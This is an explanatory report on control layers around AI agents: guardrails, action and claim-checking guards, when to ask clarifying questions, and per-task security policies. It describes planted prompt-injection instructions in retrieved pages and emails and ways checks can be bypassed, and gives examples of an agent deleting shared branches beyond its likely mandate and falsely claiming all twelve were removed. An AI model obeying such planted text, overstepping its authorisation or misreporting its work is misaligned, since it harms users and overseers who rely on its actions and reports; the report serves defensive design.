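# Control layers around AI models: capturing intent, checking outputs, and the cost in speed and freedom

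## What a control layer around a model is

A control layer is software that sits between a person, an AI model and the tools the model can use. It receives the person's request, the model's output text and the model's proposed actions, and it can change, delay or stop any of them. Programmers also call it middleware, an older word for a program that stands between two others. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes middleware as software that intercepts a call, does its own work and then withdraws.

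The model inside a control layer is usually a foundation model. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for a large model trained on massive amounts of broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. On its own, such a model only turns input into output. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop and acts on what they return. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's parts as a model, tools and instructions. The user states an overall goal, and the agent breaks it into steps and works through them.

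Each step that involves the outside world begins as a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a command to run, words to search for or a sum to pay. The model cannot carry out the request itself. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) follows a single request through a small coding agent and shows that a proposed change to a file remains model output until the surrounding program accepts the call and dispatches it. A control layer does its most consequential work after the model outputs a call and before the program dispatches it.

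Control layers have no settled vocabulary. Li calls the whole program around the model a harness and describes it as a control layer. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, call their system a "cognitive runtime" and one part of it an "AI firewall". The most common word is guardrail, which *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) restricts to mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action while the agent is running. This report also uses three other terms. Intent capture is any step that establishes and records what the user wants. An epistemic guard checks whether a model's statement has support in sources, records or sufficient confidence, and an action guard checks a tool call before it runs.

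"Intent capture" and "epistemic guard" are descriptive labels, not terms from an established standard. "Epistemic Guard" is also the name of a software library, while *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) defines an action guard as "an epistemic precondition", a condition about knowledge that must hold before an action can proceed. It is therefore more useful to compare products by what each check reads and what it can stop than by the names they use.

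### One request, five points of intervention

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a software project. Local branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The request doesn't specify which branches the programmer means or how old a branch must be to qualify.

**The incoming request.** A layer can act before the model receives anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach small programs called hooks to fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, a hook that runs when a user submits a prompt can reject the prompt or add text for the model to read with it. Here the added text might say that most of the branches on the server belong to other people. A layer could also ask the programmer whether the request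 covers only local branches or the shared ones too.

**Retrieved material.** The agent then reads the list of branches, the date of the last change to each, and perhaps a page of team guidelines. The page may be out of date or contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the hope that a model will follow it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails library, describes "retrieval rails" that filter documents so that only trusted material reaches the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder approach. In auto mode, a setting in which software takes over most approvals from the user, a scan checks whatever the agent reads for signs of hijacking. If it finds any, it adds a warning and passes the material on.

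A control layer can check an action the model proposes before it runs. Suppose the model emits a tool call to delete every branch on the server whose name matches a pattern. The layer can first test whether the call is well formed, meaning that the tool exists and the arguments have the right shape. Li's design returns a malformed call to the model with a rejection and leaves the environment untouched. *LEANGUARD* (2026) stresses that permission is a separate matter, since a well-formed command may still be one that nobody authorised. The layer can let the deletion run, refuse it, hold it, refer it to a person or limit it to local branches. Anthropic records a case in which an agent issued such a deletion on the server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

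A control layer can also check **the action's result**. Suppose the command ran, and the server replies that it deleted eleven branches and refused to delete a twelfth. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) redacts or normalises tool output before the model or the host program receives it, so a password in an error message need not reach either of them. The layer can also log the reply, but inspecting it cannot bring the branches back. Similarly, a Claude Code hook that runs after a tool call can report a problem to the model, but the tool has already run. Actions that are hard to reverse therefore have to be checked before they run.

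In its final answer, the model writes that it has removed all twelve old branches and that their contents were safely merged into the main project. The log contradicts the first claim. The second may be true, but the log contains no evidence either way. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a library built to check claims like the first. A program outside the agent's own process signs a receipt for every tool call, recording whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. Before the user receives the reply, a second program picks out sentences that assert a completed action and looks for a matching receipt of success for each one. To check the claim about merging, a guard would also have to consult the project's history.

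In a long task, a single request passes through the three middle points repeatedly, and the divisions between them are partly conventional. Anthropic's scan treats a file the agent has read and the output of a command alike, since both arrive as tool results. NVIDIA also lists five kinds of check, but it includes one on the course of the conversation and groups a tool's arguments and results together. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023) already described separate guardrails for user input, retrieved data and tool execution, with intermediate ones for the steps of a workflow.

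### What a layer adds to training, and where it stops

Developers also control models by training them. Lu and colleagues distinguish model-level risk control from system-level control, which includes guardrails and verifiers. Model-level control includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and the developer adjusts its parameters towards the responses they prefer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a layer that limits what an agent may do and leaves what the model tends to output to training. Epistemic guards do inspect what the model outputs, but only once the output is finished, and they don't change the model either.

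A control layer can check records that were not in the model's training data, such as an order placed this afternoon. The agents in *LEANGUARD* handle orders, refunds and account changes, where permission may depend on an order's current status, what the customer has seen or authorised, or whether somebody has already tried the same operation. A company could instead put the record in the prompt, which often helps, but the result then depends on the model reading the record correctly and giving it due weight. A separate check can consult the record every time a refund comes up.

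A control layer can also hold rules specific to one organisation. A company that rents a model over the internet has little access to its inner workings, and the model's developer is unlikely to train a special version to follow that company's policy on code branches. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) places guardrails between the model and all the other components of a system, partly so that the agent can meet the standards of a given industry or organisation. In auto mode, Claude Code at first trusts only the code repository in which the user is working, and a company can add its own servers and storage to the list. These changes need no retraining. Claude Code normally applies an edit to a hook as soon as somebody saves the settings file.

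A control layer cannot supply information that neither it nor its sources contain. Lu and colleagues note that incomplete or biased data will lead an automatic verifier into error. If no record shows that a colleague still needs the branch "payments-test", no check will discover that need, and the only remedy is to ask someone who knows. Records can also be wrong. Maxwell's library does not protect against a tool that reports success while misstating its own condition. Similarly, the mechanism in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) governs what an agent may claim about its own past, but does not certify that anything is true of the outside world.

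A control layer also cannot govern anything that does not pass through it. Maxwell's guarantee fails if the agent can get around the checking program, for instance by using the command line directly. Ordinary products have such routes. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes checks that wrap the functions a developer has defined; as of March 2026, the toolkit's hosted tools and built-in shell did not go through them. A team could put a careful check on its own function for deleting branches, but an agent that also had the built-in shell could still delete them unchecked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes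 the side effect.

A check can also break without stopping the action it was meant to examine. On most events, Claude Code proceeds if a hook crashes or times out, unless the person who set up the hook configured it to block on failure.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Even a working check makes two kinds of mistakes. This table uses invented counts for an action guard that examines 1,000 tool calls, of which 50 are bad.

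| | Guard stops it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action | 19 (false positives) | 931 | 950 |
| Bad action | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the guard stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of bad actions that it lets through, here 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. The same definitions apply to an epistemic guard, with statements in place of actions.

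Each rate has its own denominator, and forgetting this causes much confusion. The guard in the table has a false positive rate of only 2 per cent, yet 19 of the 59 actions it stopped, about a third, were acceptable. Acceptable actions are so much more common than bad ones that even a small share of them makes up a large part of what the guard stops. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This guard is right 97.1 per cent of the time, but a guard that never stopped anything would be right 95 per cent of the time and would miss every bad action. Making a guard quicker to block will usually catch more bad actions but also stop more acceptable ones.

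Using the table also requires someone to decide which row each action belongs in. A command to delete remote branches is acceptable only if the programmer meant to delete them, so the error rates of an action guard depend on a judgement about intent.

### Agent autonomy, user freedom and who sets the rules

Agent autonomy is how much the system does without asking a person. User freedom is the user's power to get what they legitimately ask for, to judge the result, and to change or override the rules. The two are easy to confuse because a user who no longer has to click "approve" may well feel freer.

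Suppose a company's programmers approve every command an agent runs. One of them wants to delete four remote branches she created, so the agent proposes the command, she approves it, and the branches are deleted. The company then installs a layer that lets the agent run most commands without approval, and an administrator adds a rule that no agent may delete anything from the shared server. The agent now has more autonomy because it can work for an hour without interrupting her. But she has less freedom, even if the company has good reason for the rule, which protects her colleagues' branches. She can no longer have the agent delete her own branches, she can't override the rule, and she sees fewer of the individual commands she could use to judge its work.

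Three parties may help set such rules: the developer of the model or the layer, the organisation that deploys it, and the user. AI companies already rank similar parties in the documents that govern how their models behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a few hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Its stated aim is to maximise user freedom and developer control within safety constraints. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the parties Claude serves as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. These documents are addressed to the model, whereas a control layer enforces its ranking by controlling who can edit which settings.

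In auto mode, Anthropic fixes the instructions for working out what an action really does and how to read the user's authorisation, but leaves three slots open for what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. With hooks, an administrator can install checks that users cannot switch off. Users can add their own checks unless the administrator has blocked them. ElephantBroker has four ranks of authority, which are ordinary participant, team lead, organisation administrator and system administrator. These arrangements determine who can set a rule, but not whether they should have that power. That question matters most to ordinary users, who have the lowest rank in both products.

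## Deciding when to ask the user what they want

When a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent can guess whether she means the shared branches too, or it can ask her. A wrong guess wastes work and may do damage. A question takes up her time and can delay the job if she is away. An approval prompt comes later, when the agent has already chosen an action and needs permission to take it.

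### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much knowing something before acting improves the outcome on average. A question isn't worth asking if the trouble of asking it outweighs that improvement.

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the programmer means only the local branches and a 0.3 probability that she means the shared ones as well. The right clean-up is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. An agent that acts on the more likely reading provides an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent that asks and gets a clear answer always provides 10, minus the burden of answering the question. Asking is therefore better whenever that burden is less than 3.

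M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula, which in words is:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The average covers all the answers the user might give. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question is worth nothing, even if the agent would learn a lot about the user. Unclear answers also lower the question's value. If half of the programmer's replies left the agent as uncertain as before, the question would be worth 1.5 instead of 3.

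Users can often correct a wrong result afterwards. Suppose a correction restores the full value of 10 but places a burden of k on the programmer. Acting on the guess is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − k) = 10 − 0.3k, so asking is better only if the burden of the question is less than 0.3k. With k at 2, the limit is 0.6, a fifth of what it was without corrections. Much everyday work is like this. For example, it is easier to look at a draft and say "shorter" than to answer questions about length beforehand.

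Damage has the opposite effect. If the wrong clean-up were worth -10 to the programmer instead of 0, acting on the guess would be worth 4 and a question would be worth up to 6. With the branches, one mistake is worse than the other. If the agent deletes too little, the programmer can tell it to do the server as well, but if it deletes too much, a colleague may lose work. So as long as the local reading is more likely and copies of the local branches exist elsewhere, the agent can do the local clean-up and report what it left alone. If the shared reading were more likely, the same odds of 0.7 to 0.3 would call for a question. These sums leave out at least one drawback of asking, that people may check a result less carefully after answering questions about it.

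People seem to weigh uncertainty and possible losses when deciding whether to ask, though only roughly as the theory prescribes. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call the value of a perfect answer "expected regret" and tested its influence in two experiments with imagined situations. In the first, 125 people chose replies for characters such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the list was long and they had no clue to the customer's taste. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it. In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask for clarification after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" A little doubt about the instruction raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and further doubt added nothing measurable. A more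 serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only 4 or 5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. The second experiment seems to support only a weaker claim, that people tend to ask whenever there is any doubt and adjust slightly for the stakes.

### Estimating the value before asking

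In practice, nobody gives the agent figures like 0.7 and 0.3. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to estimate them without further training.

At each turn, the model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then drafts one or more possible actions and scores each one against every guess. The value of acting now is the weighted average of those scores minus a penalty for the action.

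REVOIR estimates the value of a question by simulating the user's reply. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it picks an intention from its weighted list and writes the answer that a user with this intention would give. It then revises the weights based on that answer and works out how good its best action would be. The value of asking is the average of these results over the simulated answers, minus the burden on the user of reading the question and writing a reply. REVOIR asks only if this exceeds the value of acting. If the user can correct a finished result, the model simulates corrections in the same way and adds their benefit to the value of acting, as in the sum with k.

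Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares meals in a simulated household for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences the agent satisfies. REVOIR scored 59 per cent for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt and 56 per cent for new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask questions scored 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even a policy of always asking scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

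Comparing asking with acting does not fully explain this result. Without the example profiles, REVOIR scored about 50 per cent, the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions. Tracking each preference separately also helped it substantially. Because the rival methods did not account for the burden of asking, the experimenters set the penalty for each question close to zero, so ADAPT is a weak test of how REVOIR weighs better results against a user's time. The users were also simulated and answered from a fixed set of true preferences, whereas a real person may not have thought about a detail such as milk until the food arrives.

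A simpler rule is to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all readings are equally likely and zero when only one remains. The two readings of the branch request have an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the right clean-up were worth 0.1 instead of 10, the value of the question would drop from 3 to 0.03, but the entropy would stay the same. A threshold rule treats these cases the same, so the system will ask about trifles or leave serious doubts unresolved, depending on the threshold.

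On CondAmbigQA, a benchmark of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, rules based on uncertainty were nearly as correct as REVOIR when the first answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The difference was greater when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. In tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method. Extra reasoning did not replace the explicit comparison, because GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when given more computation to think before replying, and its answers improved only unevenly.

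A threshold has the advantage of not needing an estimate of how serious a mistake would be. REVOIR gets that estimate from a language model. In these tests, the same model also interprets the request, so if it misreads the request, it may misjudge the stakes too. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a first question whose main use is to make a better second one possible.

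### When the answer arrives

In a long job, a user's answer becomes less useful as the agent does more work based on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this loss experimentally in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026). They removed information, mostly about the goal, the inputs or the constraints, to create 84 task variants, and ran these more than 6,000 times with four models. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information, but a message supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions that the same model had needed with the full request.

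The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
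| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10 per cent of the way through a task restored nearly all the lost success, but by 70 per cent it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment, the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, and without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When told at the start that the user wanted CSV, a plain table format, the agent did the job correctly. By the halfway point, two of the three models had steps to discard,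 and at 90 per cent all three had finished the wrong file. A missing input does less harm than a missing goal because an agent can often find the input itself. For example, an agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customer records can list the tables and look.

The paper estimates that information about inputs is useful until about halfway through the job. On MCP-Atlas, the evidence for the later part of that period is thin. Most of the benefit had gone by 30 per cent of the way through, and agents given the information at the halfway point achieved 0.36, barely above the 0.33 they achieved without it. The code repairs support the estimate better, with 0.79 at halfway against 0.63 without the information.

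In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues make a stronger claim, that clarification of any kind after the middle of the job leaves the agent worse off than none. Their data contradict this. In the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a missing constraint, the success rate was 0.68 when the constraint arrived 90 per cent of the way through the job and 0.56 when it never arrived. Late goals and inputs also helped in SWE-Bench Pro. The claim does fit the results for missing inputs in MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 when the input arrived at 90 per cent and 0.33 when it never arrived, but that gap comes from only 28 combinations of task and model. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that neither benchmark supports the idea that late constraints do harm.

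The code-repair results may slightly overstate how useful late answers are. Some of these tasks took only one action when the model had the full request, so all five messages, including the "90 per cent" one, arrived at the first action. On a third benchmark, of simulated office work, the models failed so often even with full information that timing made little visible difference. The experiment also didn't account for the burden of interrupting the user, and it supplied correct information without the agent having to ask. The results support asking about the goal before doing any work that depends on it, but they give no good reason to suppress a late question when the agent discovers a real gap in its information.

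### How often models ask

The same researchers ran 300 further sessions on the office tasks with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues present these as natural rates, but they had told the models that critical information might be missing and that they should use the tool to get it. Even with those instructions, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Claude.

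Newer models still rarely ask questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated users. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent. The tasks differ too much from those in the May experiment to show whether models have improved. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated.

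Success rates can hide an agent's failure to ask, because some guesses are right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites for a person whose surroundings they see in first-person images. Its reviewers checked 23 successful runs by a model called Terra on ambiguous requests. In 20 of them, Terra picked the right item without asking, even though at least two candidates still fitted the request and nothing on the screen showed which one the person wanted.

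How often an agent asks the user what they want depends heavily on the harness around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total, on tasks with complete, ambiguous or missing information. Rates of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. Developers can therefore change how readily an agent asks by changing the control layer, without changing the model.

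Huang and colleagues' results also show that relying on agents to ask is likely to fall short when a constraint is unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, which made the problem visible. An unclear constraint reduced completion by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73. They estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would rescue much of the unfinished work but leave most of the constraint violations in place. This is plausibly because an agent that doesn't know about a rule, such as the ban on touching colleagues' branches, can break it without meeting any obstacle that would prompt a question. The organisation has to supply such rules in advance, or a check has to consult them before the action runs.

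Asking more often also causes errors. On 156 clear tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted the runs in which an agent made no change, failed the task and ended with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs, the most of the 11 models, and had the lowest success rate, at 81.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so least, in 2.6 per cent of runs, and had the highest success rate, at 94.2 per cent. It also never asked about the underspecified office tasks, so its low rate of asking helps or hurts depending on the mix of clear and vague requests. A team that measures only how often an agent asks about vague requests will miss the unnecessary questions about clear ones. In *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how accurately they separated vague requests from clear ones.

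### What to ask

A clarifying question can come at the right time and still fail to get the information the model needs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a simulated user who asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had been instructed to clarify, but not trained to, replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, which was the detail it needed to choose between the figures. It learned that the user meant the end of 2019 and answered correctly.

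By default, models tend to ask generic, safe questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to the lack of any training signal for reducing uncertainty. It adds one by rewarding questions that narrow down the user's goal and improve the later tool calls.

CIGAsk, the training method of Li and colleagues, rewards the choice to ask separately from the content of the question. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly. To score the content, a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The more the reply raises that probability, the higher the reward for the question. The generic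 question in the example gets almost no reward for content because the user's reply contained nothing new.

On PACIFIC, a benchmark of financial questions with a simulated user, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. When the researchers removed the reward for choosing whether to ask, it asked on only 17 per cent of the ambiguous requests. When they removed the reward for content, it still asked on 76 per cent, but the overlap between its answers after a question and the correct answers fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Deciding to ask and finding a good question thus appear to be partly separate skills. However, these results come from single training runs, and the method needs data with each request already labelled as clear or ambiguous.

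A 26 per cent rate of asking about clear requests also produces many needless questions, because only about 16 per cent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, 1,000 requests would lead to about 140 questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones, so about 60 per cent of the questions would be needless. A team adopting such a model would have to decide whether its users will accept that.

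Relevance to the outcome matters as well as clarity. M R and colleagues describe a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably better. To train a small model to make such choices, they took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered in its final description.

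Training raised the share of recovered details from 28 to 78 per cent, with the number of questions unchanged and simulated users answering all of them. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14 per cent, so the gain came from asking rather than better guessing.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 76 people. Few data in this area come from human users. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wished. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and each round was about a minute and a half shorter with the trained assistant. Its images were also slightly but consistently closer to the photographs.

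The trained assistant saved less effort than the number of answers suggests. Its questions were about 21 words longer and the replies about 17 words longer, so the average exchange grew from 195 to 267 words. The assistant also didn't have to judge when to stop, because it kept asking until the participant had had enough. In simulations that left this decision to the assistant, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Unlike most users, the participants could look at the photograph at any time and knew exactly what they wanted. Someone who is still making up their mind may find the same questions much harder to answer.

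### Looking before asking, and sharing one person's attention

Besides guessing or asking, an agent can look for the answer itself. The server records who created each branch, so the agent doesn't need to ask the programmer which ones are hers. But searching takes time and may fail. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out how quickly it stops being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 14 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

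The same mathematical model gives a reason to ask early that doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is. If the agent has other work that doesn't need the answer, it can send the question, carry on, and lose little or no time waiting. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one before the user replies. The agent can do neither if the control layer halts the whole job at every question.

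Many people now run several agents at once and have to divide their attention among all the agents' questions. Wang and colleagues prove that the best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions together, so a layer cannot find it by scoring each agent's question separately. Their scheduling rule estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases, it reduced the total penalty for delay, searching and interruption by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent's odds of finding things for itself are known, but real agents would have to estimate those odds.

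For the branch request, a layer could have the agent look up who created each branch and ask the programmer one question before it touches the server: "Four of the old branches on the server are yours. Shall I delete those too?" The agent could tidy the local branches while it waits. Her answer may be useful again next month. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) values a question by its effect on later tasks as well as the present one. Suppose a correction burdens her by 2 units and a question by 1. The question isn't worth asking for a single clean-up, where it saves only 0.6 units. Over five clean-ups, the same answer would save 3 units, provided that she wants the same thing each time, the agent would otherwise guess afresh, and the layer has kept her answer in a form it can apply.

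## Writing the user's intent down in a form that can be checked

A user's answer to a clarifying question is just one more line in the conversation. The agent may act on it an hour later, after dozens of tool calls, and a program that checks the action needs something to compare it with. A second model can read the user's authorisation from the conversation, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Alternatively, the intent can be written down once, in a form that every later check can use.

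A record of the user's intent has to cover the goal, the permitted targets, the limits and whatever the user left undecided. The target needs its own entry because people can be clear about an action and vague about what to apply it to. In "Delete the old one", for example, the action is clear, but the target is unclear if several things are old. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on instructions for running software systems and varies the clarity of the action and of the target separately.

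### A record for "cancel my job"

Suppose a researcher uses a computing cluster, a group of machines that many people share. Each program she submits is a job, which waits in a queue until a machine is free. She tells an agent, "Cancel my job." The queue lists two jobs under her account. Job 807 has been running for nine hours, and job 812 is still waiting. The agent asks which one she means, and she replies, "The one that's waiting." The agent could then write this record:

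| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Cancel my job." "The one that's waiting." | User's exact words |
| Action | Cancel | User |
| Number of jobs | One | User, who wrote "job" |
| Owner | The account she is logged in to | User wrote "my"; agent inferred the account |
| Target | Job 812 | Agent, from her answer and the queue |
| Condition | Job 812 is still waiting when the command runs | Agent, from her answer |
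| Forbidden | Stopping job 807; deleting any files | Agent |
| Finished when | The queue shows job 812 as cancelled | Agent |
| Undecided | What to do if job 812 starts first | Nobody; ask her |

The researcher supplied the action and the number, and said that the job was hers and was waiting. The agent inferred the rest. Its inferences are sensible but could be wrong. For example, she may have submitted the job she has in mind from a second account. The source column shows a reviewer where to look for such a mistake. It also supports a simple rule that the agent may correct its own inferences when it finds new evidence, but only the researcher may change what she said.

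Recording what is undecided keeps the agent from filling the gap with a guess. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a sample record for rebooking an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. The record requires arrival before the meeting starts and the same cabin class unless somebody approves a change, and its entry for a missing meeting time is "ask". In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the system keeps the original intent unchanged and stores each new interpretation as a separate version, so a reinterpretation cannot replace the request unnoticed.

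### Four kinds of record

Existing systems use narrower records than this one. They differ mainly in what the check compares the record with.

| Form | What it might contain here | Who writes it | What the check compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for approval | "Find your waiting job, cancel it, report back" | The agent | What the user has in mind |
| Policy for one task | "Allow the cancel command only for job 812" | A model, from the request | Each tool call |
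| Structured intent | Action: cancel. Target: job 812. Reason: its owner asked | The agent's model, for each action | Standing rules and the current state of the system |
| Declared type and reason | Type: lasting change. Reason: "Cancel the waiting job" | The agent's model, for each command | What the command changed |

A model writes the record in all four cases, and only the plan always goes to the user before anything runs. Only she knows what she meant, so her approval is a valuable check. But a program cannot enforce a plan written in ordinary prose. An agent with approval to "cancel the waiting job" could still send a command that cancels all her jobs in the queue.

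The user can instead approve the rules that a program will enforce. Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), can show the user a list of permitted tool calls, with a reason for each, before the agent starts. This helps only if the user reads the list, and people who must approve many prompts tend to pay less attention to each.

### A policy for each task

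Conseca was an early attempt to generate a separate policy for every task. A language model writes the policy and an ordinary program enforces it. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and whatever information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't receive the text of incoming emails, where an attacker could plant instructions.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent emails about work. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice's account to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent". It also forbids the agent to delete anything. A program can apply these rules reliably, but Alice never mentioned the subject line. If a colleague emailed her with the subject "Server room flooding", the policy would block a reply with the same subject.

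Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has since replaced. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some tasks failed under Conseca because its policy blocked unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent couldn't find another way to finish. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

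Conseca fixes its policy at the start, so it struggles with a request such as "do what my manager's email asks". The right permissions depend on an email that the policy model may not read. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during the task. After a tool returns new information, a language model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the system accepts P′ automatically only when

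A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, a messaging service, so the policy must allow three more tools, and adding them requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the system automatically restricts messages to that name. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to send the inbox to a stranger, the most it can do to the policy is trigger another request for approval.

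On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on an agent using GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Without updates, the first policy reduced the share to 2.5 per cent. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, and the test that produced the 1.0 per cent figure approved all of these automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack succeeded.

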